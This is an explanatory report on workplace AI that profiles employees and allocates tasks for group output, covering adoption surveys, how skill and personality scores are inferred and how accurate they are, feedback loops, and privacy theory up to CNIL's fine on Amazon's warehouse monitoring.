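# Workplace AI that profiles workers and optimises for the group: privacy, consent and autonomy

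## How software came to allocate, monitor and evaluate work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, fully or partly, what human managers used to do: assign tasks, schedule shifts, monitor work and evaluate the results. Some of this software follows fixed if-then rules that a programmer wrote, and some uses artificial intelligence (AI) to find patterns in large amounts of data and make predictions. A few of these systems also keep a profile of each worker's skills, habits and style, and use the profiles to allocate tasks across a workforce in a way that maximises some total, such as a team's output. These systems raise questions of privacy, consent and autonomy because they need detailed data about individuals, the employer usually runs them, and the allocation that is best for the total may differ from the one a given worker would choose.

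The "scientific management" of the early twentieth century, also known as Taylorism, applied a rudimentary form of data analysis to factory work. Car makers brought in computer-integrated manufacturing in the mid-1980s, and call centres had software for monitoring employees' performance in the 1990s (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*). The term "algorithmic management" dates from 2015. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) traces it to an article by Lee and colleagues on ride-hailing platforms, whose software allocated, coordinated and assessed drivers' work without a conventional employer. Conventional firms then adopted the same methods as computing became cheaper, and the COVID-19 pandemic added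 to demand because managers wanted software to supervise people working from home. Platform software typically controls work in real time with very little human involvement, while software in conventional firms more often supports a manager, who makes the final decision.

People analytics, a related term, means the analysis of data about employees to inform decisions on hiring, tasks, teams, pay or promotion. A personnel department that studies five years of records to find out why new recruits leave is doing people analytics, but if the result is a memo, no software has taken over any part of a manager's job. A program that gives the next order to whichever warehouse picker is free is algorithmic management, but it involves hardly any analysis of people. The two overlap where the results of the analysis feed a tool that allocates, monitors or evaluates work. Riso and colleagues report a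 similar division in the research literature between personnel uses, such as recruitment and appraisal, and operational uses, such as task allocation and workflow coordination. The uses are not strictly separate in practice, because a record that a firm collects to coordinate today's work can be used next year as evidence for a promotion.

### What the tools do, and how many firms have them

The most detailed list of uses is in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sorts 15 uses into three groups. Instruction tools allocate schedules and work activities, assign clients to workers, or tell workers how to do a task. Monitoring tools are the largest group, with seven uses. Some track work time, work speed or whether a task is complete, while others collect more personal information, such as the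 tone of calls and emails, the worker's location, and signs of fatigue. Evaluation tools set targets, reward good performance, sanction poor performance or maintain a leaderboard.

A single product can belong to more than one group. Euronews (2025) describes route-planning software in French logistics that instructs drivers by giving them traffic information and delivery locations in real time. A joint report by the European Commission and the International Labour Organisation found that it can also lead to extensive monitoring of drivers.

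For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries to find out how common the 15 uses are. In the United States, 90% of managers said that their firm had adopted at least one of the tools. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan the figure was 40%. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, whereas most Japanese adopters used only one type. Among European firms, 69% had instruction tools and 67% had monitoring tools, but only 35% had evaluation tools. Firms in all six countries were more likely to let software reward good work (23%) than sanction bad work (14%).

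The OECD attributes these high overall rates to its broad definition. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses any one of 15 tools, and the definition covers collecting data about workers even if the data is never processed, so an electronic time clock is enough. A 2024 employer survey with narrower questions found much lower rates. The EU's agency for safety and health at work surveyed more than 41,000 establishments, and only 9% said that they used machines or computers to allocate tasks, working time or shifts automatically, while 7% said that they used them to monitor workers' performance or behaviour. Riso and colleagues attribute the gap between the surveys partly to the wording and partly to the sample, since the OECD concentrated on larger firms in a few countries.

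Employer surveys also count a firm in full even if its software affects only a few of its staff. Surveys of workers avoid this problem. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, uses 2024 interviews in which employees were asked how computer programs affected their own work. Among employees in the EU, 19% said a program monitored their performance, 18% that it allocated their tasks and 10% that it determined their working hours. Algorithmic management was most common in finance, information and communications, and transport. Workers' answers depend on the wording of the question too. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, who surveyed 70,316 people by telephone in late 2024 and early 2025, found that 24% of EU workers had their working time allocated automatically, more than double Eurofound's figure for hours.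 Their question mentioned rosters and shifts as well as working time, which may explain some of the difference.

The newest figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, one of the European Commission's regular opinion polls, published on 14 October 2026 and covering small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies. The figure in the title of EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) combines algorithmic management with AI of any sort, so it includes firms whose only AI is a customer chatbot. Customer service was the most common use, at 47%, followed by monitoring performance and productivity at 36%, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30%.

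EUbusiness presents the 36% as a share of all the firms interviewed. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents the same percentages as shares of the firms that already use the tools. The second reading is more plausible, because 47% of firms cannot use the tools for customer service if only 42% use them at all. So roughly 15% of the firms in the poll (36% of the 42%) use AI or algorithmic management to monitor performance, which is much closer to the workers' answers than to the OECD's. Ninety percent of the companies said that people take the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated.

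### A profile of each worker and a total over all of them

These surveys mostly count fairly simple software. Systems that profile workers and optimise for the group have two components, and either can exist without the other.

One component is a worker profile, a stored description of one worker. It contains facts that the worker declared, such as languages and certificates, and behaviour that the software recorded, such as the time each task took. It also contains inferred traits, which are skills, preferences or tendencies that the worker never stated and the system estimates from other data. The other component is a group objective, a total across many people that the system is designed to maximise. It might be parcels delivered by a depot, or sales across a region. Some employers and vendors describe the goal more broadly, as a benefit to patients or to society. Software cannot measure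 a benefit to society directly, so such a goal needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the number of tasks completed.

The system uses the profiles to predict how well each worker would do each waiting task. It then adds up the predictions for different ways of assigning the tasks and chooses the assignment with the highest total. A worker's preference affects the outcome only if someone has included it in the total or added a rule to protect it.

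A fixed rota serves the group by keeping the desk staffed, but it does not profile workers. It assigns them to shifts, perhaps with the late shift rotating every third week, without any estimate of what each person is like. It would run the same way if two workers changed places.

A personal productivity assistant works on the tasks its user gives it and has no group objective that would require balancing the user's time against a colleague's. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that 30% of EU workers had used an AI-powered tool for work at least once in the previous 12 months, most often for text tasks such as writing and translation. A personal assistant may still come to hold a detailed record of its user's style, which amounts to a profile.

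Some systems optimise for the group without profiling workers. A route planner, for example, might minimise the total distance a fleet drives while treating all drivers as interchangeable. It begins profiling them once the firm adds each driver's usual speed and habits to the calculation, and it may already be recording the data needed for that.

The number of people who work under AI that both profiles workers and optimises for the group is unknown. Neither the OECD's 15 uses nor Eurofound's three questions distinguish such AI from simpler ways of allocating work. Eurofound's figure of 18% for automated task allocation is a rough upper limit for EU employees. The nearest direct measure is probably the telephone survey's question about customer ratings. Riso and colleagues report that 4% of workers said such ratings determined which tasks they received. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation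 that sets duties by level of risk, addresses at least the profiling, since it treats AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or characteristics as high-risk.

### A working day

The working day described below is invented, but nearly all of the tools in it are on the OECD's list. It is set in an insurance company because finance is among the sectors where employees most often report such tools.

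Ines handles home-insurance claims in a team of sixty. A program that forecasts the number of calls drew up the rota last Thursday and set her shift to start at 8:40. The clock on her working time starts when she logs in. The software shows her one claim at a time, and the next appears when she closes the current one. She can't choose claims from a common pile.

Her profile lists her Portuguese and her certificate in flood damage, both of which she declared when she joined. It also contains her usual time for a burst pipe (22 minutes) and for a theft (31 minutes), and a score for patience with distressed callers, which the system estimated from the length of her calls and how few of them ended in a complaint. Nobody asked her about the score, and she has never seen it.

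By half past ten Ines has spoken to four families whose houses have burned. She would have liked the disputed subsidence file that came in overnight, since that kind of work leads to a senior post, but it went to her colleague Tomas. She would have handled it well enough, but the software predicts that he will close it sooner and that fire calls would take him much longer than they take her. The team closes more claims by evening if Ines takes the fires and Tomas takes the subsidence. This is an override, in which software optimising for the group gives a worker a task other than the one she would choose. Her screen has a button for declining a claim, with a box for the reason, but she isn't sure what happens to the reasons and doesn't use it.

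In the afternoon a panel suggests wording for a difficult letter, and Ines uses about half of it. Another panel shows that she is two claims short of her daily target and nineteenth on the team's leaderboard. Her supervisor has a dashboard of all sixty handlers and can move claims by hand, which he does once, for somebody with a migraine. When Ines logs out at five, the day's timings go into her profile and will affect which claims she gets tomorrow.

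### Whose interests are at stake

Ines may want varied work, a manageable number of painful calls, a route to promotion and some say over what her employer records about her. Her colleagues share many of these wishes, but each claim she declines goes to one of them, and only one person could have the subsidence file.

The employer wants to close claims at a reasonable cost and keep experienced staff. It has the most direct control over the system. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues note that employers decide when and why to monitor, which decisions to automate and which productivity benchmarks to apply. However, employers often make these choices within a product that another company designed. The software vendor has reason to prefer a system it can sell to many clients with few changes. Riso and colleagues note that the managers who deploy such products do not always fully understand them.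 This can make it hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used the tools named unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem, more than named any other. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want employers to stay responsible for software they buy, and vendors to be accountable for systems that turn out to be flawed.

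Customers want their claims settled quickly and correctly, but the number of claims closed measures only speed. A family that has lost its house may also care a lot about who answers the phone. The public is less directly affected, and its interests can favour more monitoring as well as less. Riso and colleagues suggest that regulation may explain some of the software in finance and transport, where firms have to prevent insider trading and keep passengers and drivers safe.

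## How a worker profile is built and how accurate it is

The software in Ines's office sends her the urgent problems because her profile predicts that she will handle them faster than Tomas would. The allocation can only be as good as the profile, and a profile combines data of very different quality.

If a worker declares a certificate, an employer can check it with the issuer. Workers' estimates of their own ability are harder to check, and they often disagree with their supervisors' estimates. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* pooled earlier studies, with samples totalling 37,752 people, and found a correlation of only 0.22 between the two, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The low correlation does not show whose ratings were wrong.

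Recorded behaviour, such as Ines's 22 minutes for a burst pipe, is probably measured accurately, but its cause may be unclear. A handler whose claims take longer may be slow or may be getting harder claims. *A Survey of Passive Sensing for Workplace Wellbeing and Productivity* (2022) covers studies that tried to predict office workers' job performance from sensor data, including one of 603 workers and another of 554. A phone can directly record whether a driver picks it up at the wheel, which the survey describes as an Amazon practice. But no sensor directly records job performance, so the researchers in these studies used questionnaires to measure it.

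Inferred traits are the hardest to check. Ines's patience was not measured directly, and no document exists that she or her supervisor could check the score against. His dashboard may well show the score next to the 22 minutes, with the same apparent precision.

### From raw signals to a match score

The software would build the patience score in stages. The raw signals are call recordings, timestamps and the complaints log. The software turns these into features, which are numbers it can compare across people, such as average call length or complaints per hundred calls. A formula or a trained model then converts the features into a trait, say a patience of 81 out of 100. The software compares the profile with the needs of a waiting task and produces a match score, which might be a predicted handling time or a probability that the job goes well. An error at any stage passes to the next. If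 Ines's calls are long because the phone line keeps dropping, her patience score goes up and she has to speak to more families whose houses have burned.

A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can take over the middle stages because it can process what people wrote or said. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) describes one such pipeline. The pipeline searches 90 days of a worker's meeting transcripts, group messages and direct messages for one aspect of communication style at a time, such as talkativeness or humour. For each aspect, the model picks out short excerpts as evidence. In a second pass, it rates the worker from 1 to 5 on each of 92 questionnaire statements, such as "I always have a lot to say", and gives a reason for each rating. When the search finds nothing, the software enters a default rating that treats the behaviour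 as absent. This works reasonably well for anger, because people who never snap at colleagues leave no examples of it. But the search can also find nothing because the worker shows the behaviour in unrecorded conversations, such as those in the corridor.

The last stage needs an estimate of how the worker's skill compares with what the task requires. The algorithm in *Learning to Match* (2017) keeps a lower and an upper bound for each skill, adjusts them after every rated task, and takes the midpoint as its estimate. Suppose Tomas's skill at subsidence lies between 0.4 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the estimate 0.7. If he succeeds at a file that requires 0.8, the lower bound rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 0.9.

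Many companies first encounter match scores in an internal "talent marketplace", a platform that suggests vacancies and temporary projects to employees. The Conference Board's *AI Can Power an Internal Talent Marketplace* advises buyers to investigate vendors' claims, because some platforms make much more advanced use of AI than others to infer or validate skills.

### Microsoft's People Skills

Microsoft describes in unusual detail how People Skills, a service within its Microsoft 365 office software, infers employees' skills. It says the service draws on documents, emails, chats, meetings, job titles and a user's most frequent contacts. A language model then matches this material to the closest entries in a list of skills. For example, an employee who writes a document on front-end development might receive the tags "web development" or "React". The first results usually arrive within 48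 hours and are refreshed about every 30 days. The service ignores activity more than 90 days old, so it has little more than a job title to use for somebody returning from four months of parental leave.

The engine relies a good deal on job titles to infer skills. If an employee has no title, the engine infers one from the person's documents and contacts, and Microsoft warns that the inferred skills may then be less accurate. The engine can infer only skills on the skills list, which the employer can add to or edit. Administrators can also mark sensitive skills that the engine must never infer.

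Microsoft also says the engine may perform poorly for frontline and field workers, because it sees only activity in Microsoft 365, where they spend little time. Microsoft gives the same warning about soft skills, because activity about a skill is not clear evidence of using it. For example, a manager who writes a slide deck on active listening produces a lot of text about listening without showing that they listen well. In its *People Skills* FAQ for administrators, Microsoft says it aims for the system to be "accurate in aggregate", a weaker goal than accuracy about each person.

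Microsoft evaluates quality by counting how often users confirm or reject the skills that the engine suggests. This is a sensible check on obvious mistakes, but users can judge only the skills they are shown, so neither rate accounts for skills the engine missed. Users may also be slower to reject a flattering error than an insulting one. A confirmed tag also doesn't show how well somebody knows a skill such as React, only that they know it.

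People Skills supplies skills data to other Microsoft products, including the AI assistant Copilot, but does not allocate work. Managers can see totals and individual data for their teams. Microsoft says it did not design the service for performance management or employment decisions. Microsoft's *AI transparency in People Skills*, written for employees, adds that administrators are responsible for deciding how their organisation uses the data. Employees can edit their profiles or opt out of AI inference, and the profile card distinguishes inferred skills from those the employee has confirmed.

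Johnson & Johnson built a system that estimates how good people are at each skill, which is harder than tagging. Eastwood's *How companies can use AI to find and close skills gaps* describes how the company listed 41 skills it expected to need and had a language model score each of its technologists on them from 0 to 5. The model used data from personnel, recruiting, training and project-management systems. Employees also rated themselves, and the company treated a score as usable if it differed from the self-rating by less than one point. Self-ratings agree only weakly with supervisors' ratings, so this test shows mainly that the model's score matches the employee's own opinion. Still, the company told employees that the scores would not affect performance reviews, which gave them less reason to exaggerate.

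University of Gothenburg's *AI for mapping employee skills*, a summary of a journal article on the project, reports that the platform was associated with more internal moves and fewer resignations in digital jobs. Employees and managers could correct the scores, and the researchers considered this critical to making the platform work. The gains are therefore attributable to both the model and the people who corrected its scores. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much either contributed.

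### Estimating style and personality from text

Researchers who study personality inference mostly use the Big Five, a standard model that describes people by their openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They ask people to fill in a questionnaire, have a language model estimate the same traits from something those people wrote or said, and correlate the two sets of scores. Questionnaires, especially the shortest ones, measure the traits imperfectly, which lowers the correlations somewhat.

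The correlations are low when people wrote the text for other purposes. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave two models up to two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users. The models' scores, averaged over many runs of both, had correlations with self-reports ranging from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. The models were far more consistent than accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers each time it read the same posts, with agreement between single runs of about 0.9 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect. An employer who tests such a tool by running it twice could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy.

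LinkedIn profiles are closer to what an employer would use. Härtel had Microsoft Copilot assess 406 of them, and its ratings correlated with test scores at 0.24 for intelligence and 0.20 for both openness and extraversion. For less visible traits, Copilot was not reliably better than chance. It also rated people too favourably and disadvantaged some demographic groups. Tools that use video can make cruder errors. HIIG's *People Analytics* (2023) describes a test by the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk in which wearing glasses lowered an applicant's conscientiousness score in a recruiting program and wearing a headscarf raised the openness score.

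The highest recent figures are in a study from October 2026. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues) used interview transcripts from 518 people, averaging almost 3,000 words each. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini to estimate the traits, the best correlation was 0.158. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on interviews paired with questionnaire scores. On the interviews held back for testing, its correlations reached 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness, but the correlation for openness was slightly negative.

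An employer's result may well be lower than 0.718. The 518 people came from five separate studies, of firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and the interview questions differed between studies. A fine-tuned model could do well partly by recognising the group from the transcript and predicting that group's average, which would not help an employer distinguish between sixty claims handlers on the same team. Another of the study's results is consistent with this: a simpler method reached 0.581 for conscientiousness after training on 82 interviews, but did worse after training on 414. Zhu and colleagues caution that findings from the pooled sample may not hold in any single population, and they tested the fine-tuned model on only about a hundred people.

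Interviews also draw out more evidence of personality than ordinary work messages, which people rarely write to show their traits. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota (2026) found that writing prompts designed to elicit a particular trait led to more accurate scores than generic prompts, because the answers contained more relevant material.

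The study by Shang and colleagues is valuable because it used real workplace text, although it had only 20 participants, all from one organisation. The software's rating matched the worker's own in 24% of 1,840 comparisons, and the average gap was 1.39 points on the five-point scale. Within one person's profile, the correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.39, so the profile gave some indication of whether a worker was more humorous than precise. Comparisons between workers were less accurate. The correlation across people was 0.48 for expressiveness but 0.18 for preciseness, and it was often near zero for narrower aspects.

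Task allocation depends on comparisons between workers. A rough picture of Ines's strengths and weaknesses might be enough for a coach who wants to help her, but software that chooses between Ines and Tomas has to identify which of them is more precise. In the study, the software rated preciseness 1.69 points higher on average than the participants did, perhaps in part because people tidy up their messages at work. One participant accepted the evidence of a structured style but said of it, "It's about how I want to be presented."

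Soft skills are also hard to score accurately. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored 117 people's written answers for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking. The scores for the four skills were substantially correlated, which suggests that the model was partly measuring a single general impression. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine newer models on answers to behavioural interview questions. The models used so little of the five-point scale that it effectively had only about two categories.

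Even an accurate trait score may not predict what someone will do. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed people, who then answered 25 questions about dilemmas and filled in personality inventories. A second model tried to predict their answers from the transcripts. The interviews revealed people's traits, but not the rules they used to make decisions.

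### What a correlation means for one worker

Suppose a system scores two workers and gives a task to the one with the higher score. If scores and true performance follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve) with correlation r, an exact formula gives how often the system picks the better worker.

Take the difference between the two workers' scores and the difference between their true performances. If the workers are independent of each other, these differences also follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, centred on zero. The system is right whenever the two differences have the same sign. After rescaling, the score difference can be written as X and the performance difference as rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. On a graph, the point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.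 The directions that make both differences positive form a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and an equal wedge on the opposite side makes both negative. Dividing the two wedges by the full circle, 2π, gives

P(the higher-scored worker is truly better) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 60%, and a correlation of 0.5 to about 67%. The table applies the formula to some of the studies above, using the person's own questionnaire or test score as the true value.

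| Estimate | Correlation | Chance of ranking two people correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness from an interview, GPT-5 mini without extra training (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.16 | 55% |
| Extraversion from a LinkedIn profile (Härtel) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Openness from Facebook posts (Marengo and colleagues) | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness from an interview, fine-tuned model (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.72 | 75% |

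People who read LinkedIn profiles reach about the accuracy shown in the third row. *Personality perception based on LinkedIn profiles* found that readers picked the more extraverted of two people 60% of the time.

These figures are averages over all possible pairs of workers. At a correlation of 0.3, the chance that the higher-scored worker is better rises to only about 67% when the scores are two standard deviations apart, which is a large gap. When they are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the chance is about 52%.

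The percentages also overstate how useful personality scores are for allocating work, because a trait is not the same as performance. For example, conscientiousness might correlate at 0.2 with speed on a certain kind of claim, and a system's estimate of conscientiousness might correlate at 0.3 with the actual trait. If the estimate carries no other information about speed, its correlation with speed is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the system would pick the faster of two workers 52% of the time.

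An employer may still find a weak score useful. Over ten thousand assignments, a score that favours the right worker 60% of the time is clearly better than chance, and that may be enough to call it "accurate in aggregate". But it favours the wrong worker in four out of ten pairs, and neither worker can tell from the score whether theirs is one of those pairs.

### How a profile shapes its own evidence

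A profile influences which tasks a worker gets, and those tasks produce the next round of data. Ines did not get the subsidence file, so tonight her profile will gain only new timings for fires, while Tomas's will gain another subsidence case. His profile will then make him an even stronger match for the next subsidence file. A system that ranks people by demonstrated skill will treat Ines's missing record much as it would treat poor skill, even though the gap does not show that she is bad at the work. In a system with a 90-day window, like People Skills, even past experience can drop out of the evidence if a worker spends one quarter on other things.

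People who see a profile may add to its effect. HIIG gives the example of a recruiter who learns before an interview that software has classified the applicant as narcissistic, and warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A system exploits its existing data by giving each task to whoever looks best, and explores by giving some tasks to people it has less data on. *Exploration vs. Exploitation in Team Formation* (2018) models a platform that pairs up workers of unknown quality and can measure only how well each pair does. The platform can work out each worker's quality by pairing everyone with everyone else, which would take up to 59 rounds with sixty workers. The model also assumes that each worker is permanently either good or bad at the job, but real workers learn, so a rating can be out of date within months.

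Software can reserve some tasks for exploration. Before ranking anyone, an algorithm in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Online Learning for Performance Maximization in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2017) checks whether any available workers are "under-explored" for the type of task, and if so, it selects from them first. *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (2015) uses a randomised rule that explores a lot early on and less as the differences between workers become clear. Exploration can slow the work, because some claims go to handlers who may take longer over them, and a manager who looks only at this week's total will be tempted to turn it off. It mainly improves the system's knowledge of the workers and helps the workers themselves only incidentally. Once the algorithm has enough data to rank Ines below Tomas on subsidence, giving her more practice no longer serves that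 purpose.

*Using digital traces to analyze software work* (Feng, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) studied tens of millions of posts on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It found that programmers tend to learn new skills close to the ones they already have, and that these new skills are often of lower value. A system that matches people to tasks by their existing skills could well strengthen this tendency. Offering them more valuable tasks that are further from those skills might weaken it.

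### Managers' impressions are profiles too

Defenders of these systems point out that supervisors would still profile workers without the software. Ines's supervisor already has a view of who is patient and who is quick, and he acts on it when he moves claims by hand. His view may be wrong, and it is hard to inspect because he has never written it down.

There is good evidence that supervisors' judgements of workers are unreliable. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at 0.65, or 0.57 if the worker is a manager. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a finding that about a third of the variation in ratings comes from the individual rater, including how similar the rater's personality is to the worker's.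 Even when supervisors agree, they may share a bias.

Judgements of potential, which are closer to inferred traits than ratings of past work are, can be biased and affect careers. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2021) studied 30,000 management-track employees of a large retail chain. Women received higher performance ratings than men, but their potential ratings were 8.3% lower and they were 14% less likely to be promoted, according to MIT Sloan. Women went on to outperform men with the same potential rating, so the lower ratings were not accurate forecasts. The potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the promotion gap.

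Software can judge a piece of work somewhat better than people can. *From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) compared ratings of 744 work products with the consensus of outside experts. The best language models' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with that consensus, against 0.50 for the pooled ratings of ordinary human raters. By the formula above, the models would rank two pieces of work correctly 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the pooled human ratings.

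Whether software rates workers more accurately than people do depends heavily on the information it gets. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to sort the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into five equal groups by performance. It put only 0.2% of them in the bottom group, which should have held 20%. Human supervisors are known for the same leniency. But when the model was given imperfect, objective data on how online workers had done at a defined task, its ratings were much more accurate than those of people with the same data, and came close to the best estimate the data allowed. The human raters were more generous when they knew that a worker's bonus depended on their ratings, while the model's ratings did not change.

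The defenders' case is therefore strong for software that evaluates finished work or objective records, and much weaker for software that estimates patience or conscientiousness from chats. No study described here shows a language model judging a person's character better than a supervisor who has worked with them for years. A vendor's model may also misjudge quiet people at every company that buys it, whereas a supervisor who misjudges them does so in one office.

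The claim that software is easier to inspect has some support. Shang and colleagues showed each participant the excerpts behind every rating, whereas a supervisor's hunch comes with no excerpts to dispute. In 411 reviews of individual ratings, participants adopted the software's rating 31 times, settled on a middle position 42 times, and rejected the software's rating and kept their own 142 times. However, these participants had exported their own data, processed it on their own laptops and controlled what happened to it. Ines has never seen her patience score, so at present she can't inspect it any more easily than her supervisor's opinion.

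The two kinds of profile are not independent either, because software often learns from past human decisions. HIIG recalls that Amazon once tried to build a hiring algorithm from the profiles of people it had successfully hired over ten years, and that the algorithm recommended almost only men.

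## Privacy when traits are inferred and data reveal colleagues

Suppose the insurer, which estimated Ines's patience from her calls, now wants to assess her writing style too. Its software searches three months of her messages to Tomas, rates her as warm but imprecise, and sends her more distressed callers and fewer technical files. Ines wrote the messages to get help with claims, and nobody told her about the second use. Whether the insurer has invaded her privacy depends partly on what privacy is, and scholars have given several answers.

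### Three accounts of privacy

The legal scholar Charles Fried, quoted by Shmatikov in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves". This definition explains Ines's complaint well, because she chose to write to Tomas but had no say in what the software did afterwards. It fits the inferred trait less well, because Ines never held the information "preciseness, 2 out of 5" and so could not have decided whether to share it. A right to see, correct and delete inferred traits would give her some control after the fact. It is also unclear why Ines alone should have control, since Tomas wrote half of the conversation and much of it concerns customers.

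Ruth Gavison, whom Shmatikov also quotes, defined privacy as a limit on others' access to a person "through information, attention, or physical proximity". The insurer could reply that nobody gained any access, since the messages were already on its servers and Ines's supervisor now sees a score instead of the text. The best answer is probably that Gavison's definition includes attention. A supervisor who was free to read three months of chat would almost never do so, because it would take days. The time needed protected Ines even though no rule did, and software removes that protection. But a definition based only on access does not easily distinguish one use from another. A virus scanner reads the same messages just as thoroughly, and few workers would mind.

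In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum argued that information should be gathered and shared according to the norms of the setting. Her theory, contextual integrity, describes any flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type and "transmission principle", the condition under which the information moves, such as a doctor's duty of confidence. Ines's case involves two quite different flows.

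| | Ines's message | The style score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ines and her customer | Ines |
| Sender | Ines | The insurer's software |
| Recipient | Tomas | The allocation system and her supervisor |
| Type | A question about a claim | A personality trait |
| Condition | One colleague asks another for help | Automatic, without her knowledge |

This explains why Ines can object even though she sent the messages freely and the insurer could always have read them. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, acknowledges that the theory can explain how people keep a privacy interest in something they have told a trusted third party.

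In her lecture slides *Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum says, as a first approximation, that information flows respect privacy if and only if they conform to entrenched norms. If every insurer scored its staff's messages for ten years, the practice would presumably become entrenched and the privacy objection to it would disappear. Nissenbaum avoids this in her fuller theory by also considering whether a norm serves the purposes of its setting. Colleagues message each other to ask for help. If a naive question lowers someone's preciseness score, people will ask fewer of them and handle some claims worse, which is a reason to reject the new norm even if everyone is used to it.

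Privacy norms are also hard to apply to raw data. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses bare GPS coordinates, which appear to have no meaning and so seem to fall outside the norms of contextual integrity. Ines's login time is similar. Most offices have some norm about health information but none about "08:52", which becomes health information only when software connects it with something else.

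### Why secrecy does not stop an inference

Software can infer a fact that Ines has told nobody if it has data that correlates with that fact and past cases in which the employer eventually learned the truth. Employers have many such cases because their personnel files record resignations, sick leave and parental leave.

An analyst could take everyone who went on maternity leave in the past five years and look at their calendars from six months before the leave. Perhaps they had more short morning appointments than their colleagues and booked fewer trips. Neither fact is sensitive, but software can search for the combination among current staff to guess who is pregnant. An employer can use the same method to guess at illness from irregular working hours, or at plans to quit from a drop in training bookings. It may be able to infer union sympathy from who exchanges messages with a known organiser,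 without reading the messages. Business Insider reported in 2020 that Whole Foods, an American supermarket chain owned by Amazon, scored its stores on their risk of unionising, using measures that included staff turnover and racial diversity.

Ordinary office software supplies much of the data used to profile workers. Privacy International's *WFH*, a 2022 investigation of Microsoft's office products, found that an administrator could select a user and see how long they spent on calls, how many messages they exchanged and how many one-to-one meetings they attended.

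A second problem is that these inferences are often wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 employees are pregnant and have not told their employer, and a pattern in the data flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. That is 16 people who are pregnant and 49 who are not, so a flagged employee has only about a 25% chance of being pregnant. A manager who keeps flagged people off long projects harms all 65.

A system with a group objective can produce the same result without anyone asking about pregnancy. If people with more morning appointments and fewer trips have tended to leave long projects unfinished, software that maximises finished projects will assign people with that pattern fewer long projects. The profile has no "pregnant" field that an employee could find or an auditor could delete.

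The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, gives extra protection to some kinds of information, including health data and data that reveals union membership. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveals such information indirectly. The ruling helps if an employer infers an illness, but it helps less if the employer infers an intention to quit, which is not a protected category, or if a system responds to a condition without ever naming it.

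### Amazon's warehouses in France

In France, a regulator and a court applied the GDPR to very detailed measurement of workers. Amazon gives its warehouse workers handheld scanners that record every scan. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon said it used the scanners to monitor 43 quality indicators. On 27 December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million.

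In *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL explains that it found three of Amazon's indicators unlawful. The "stow machine gun" recorded an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" flagged scanner inactivity of ten minutes or more, and "latency" flagged interruptions of one to ten minutes. CNIL objected that workers might have to justify any pause, however short. It also found that Amazon had no good reason to keep all the data and resulting statistics on every worker for 31 days. Real-time data and a selection of weekly figures would be enough to help a struggling worker or move somebody to another task, and weekly statistics would be enough for appraisal and training.

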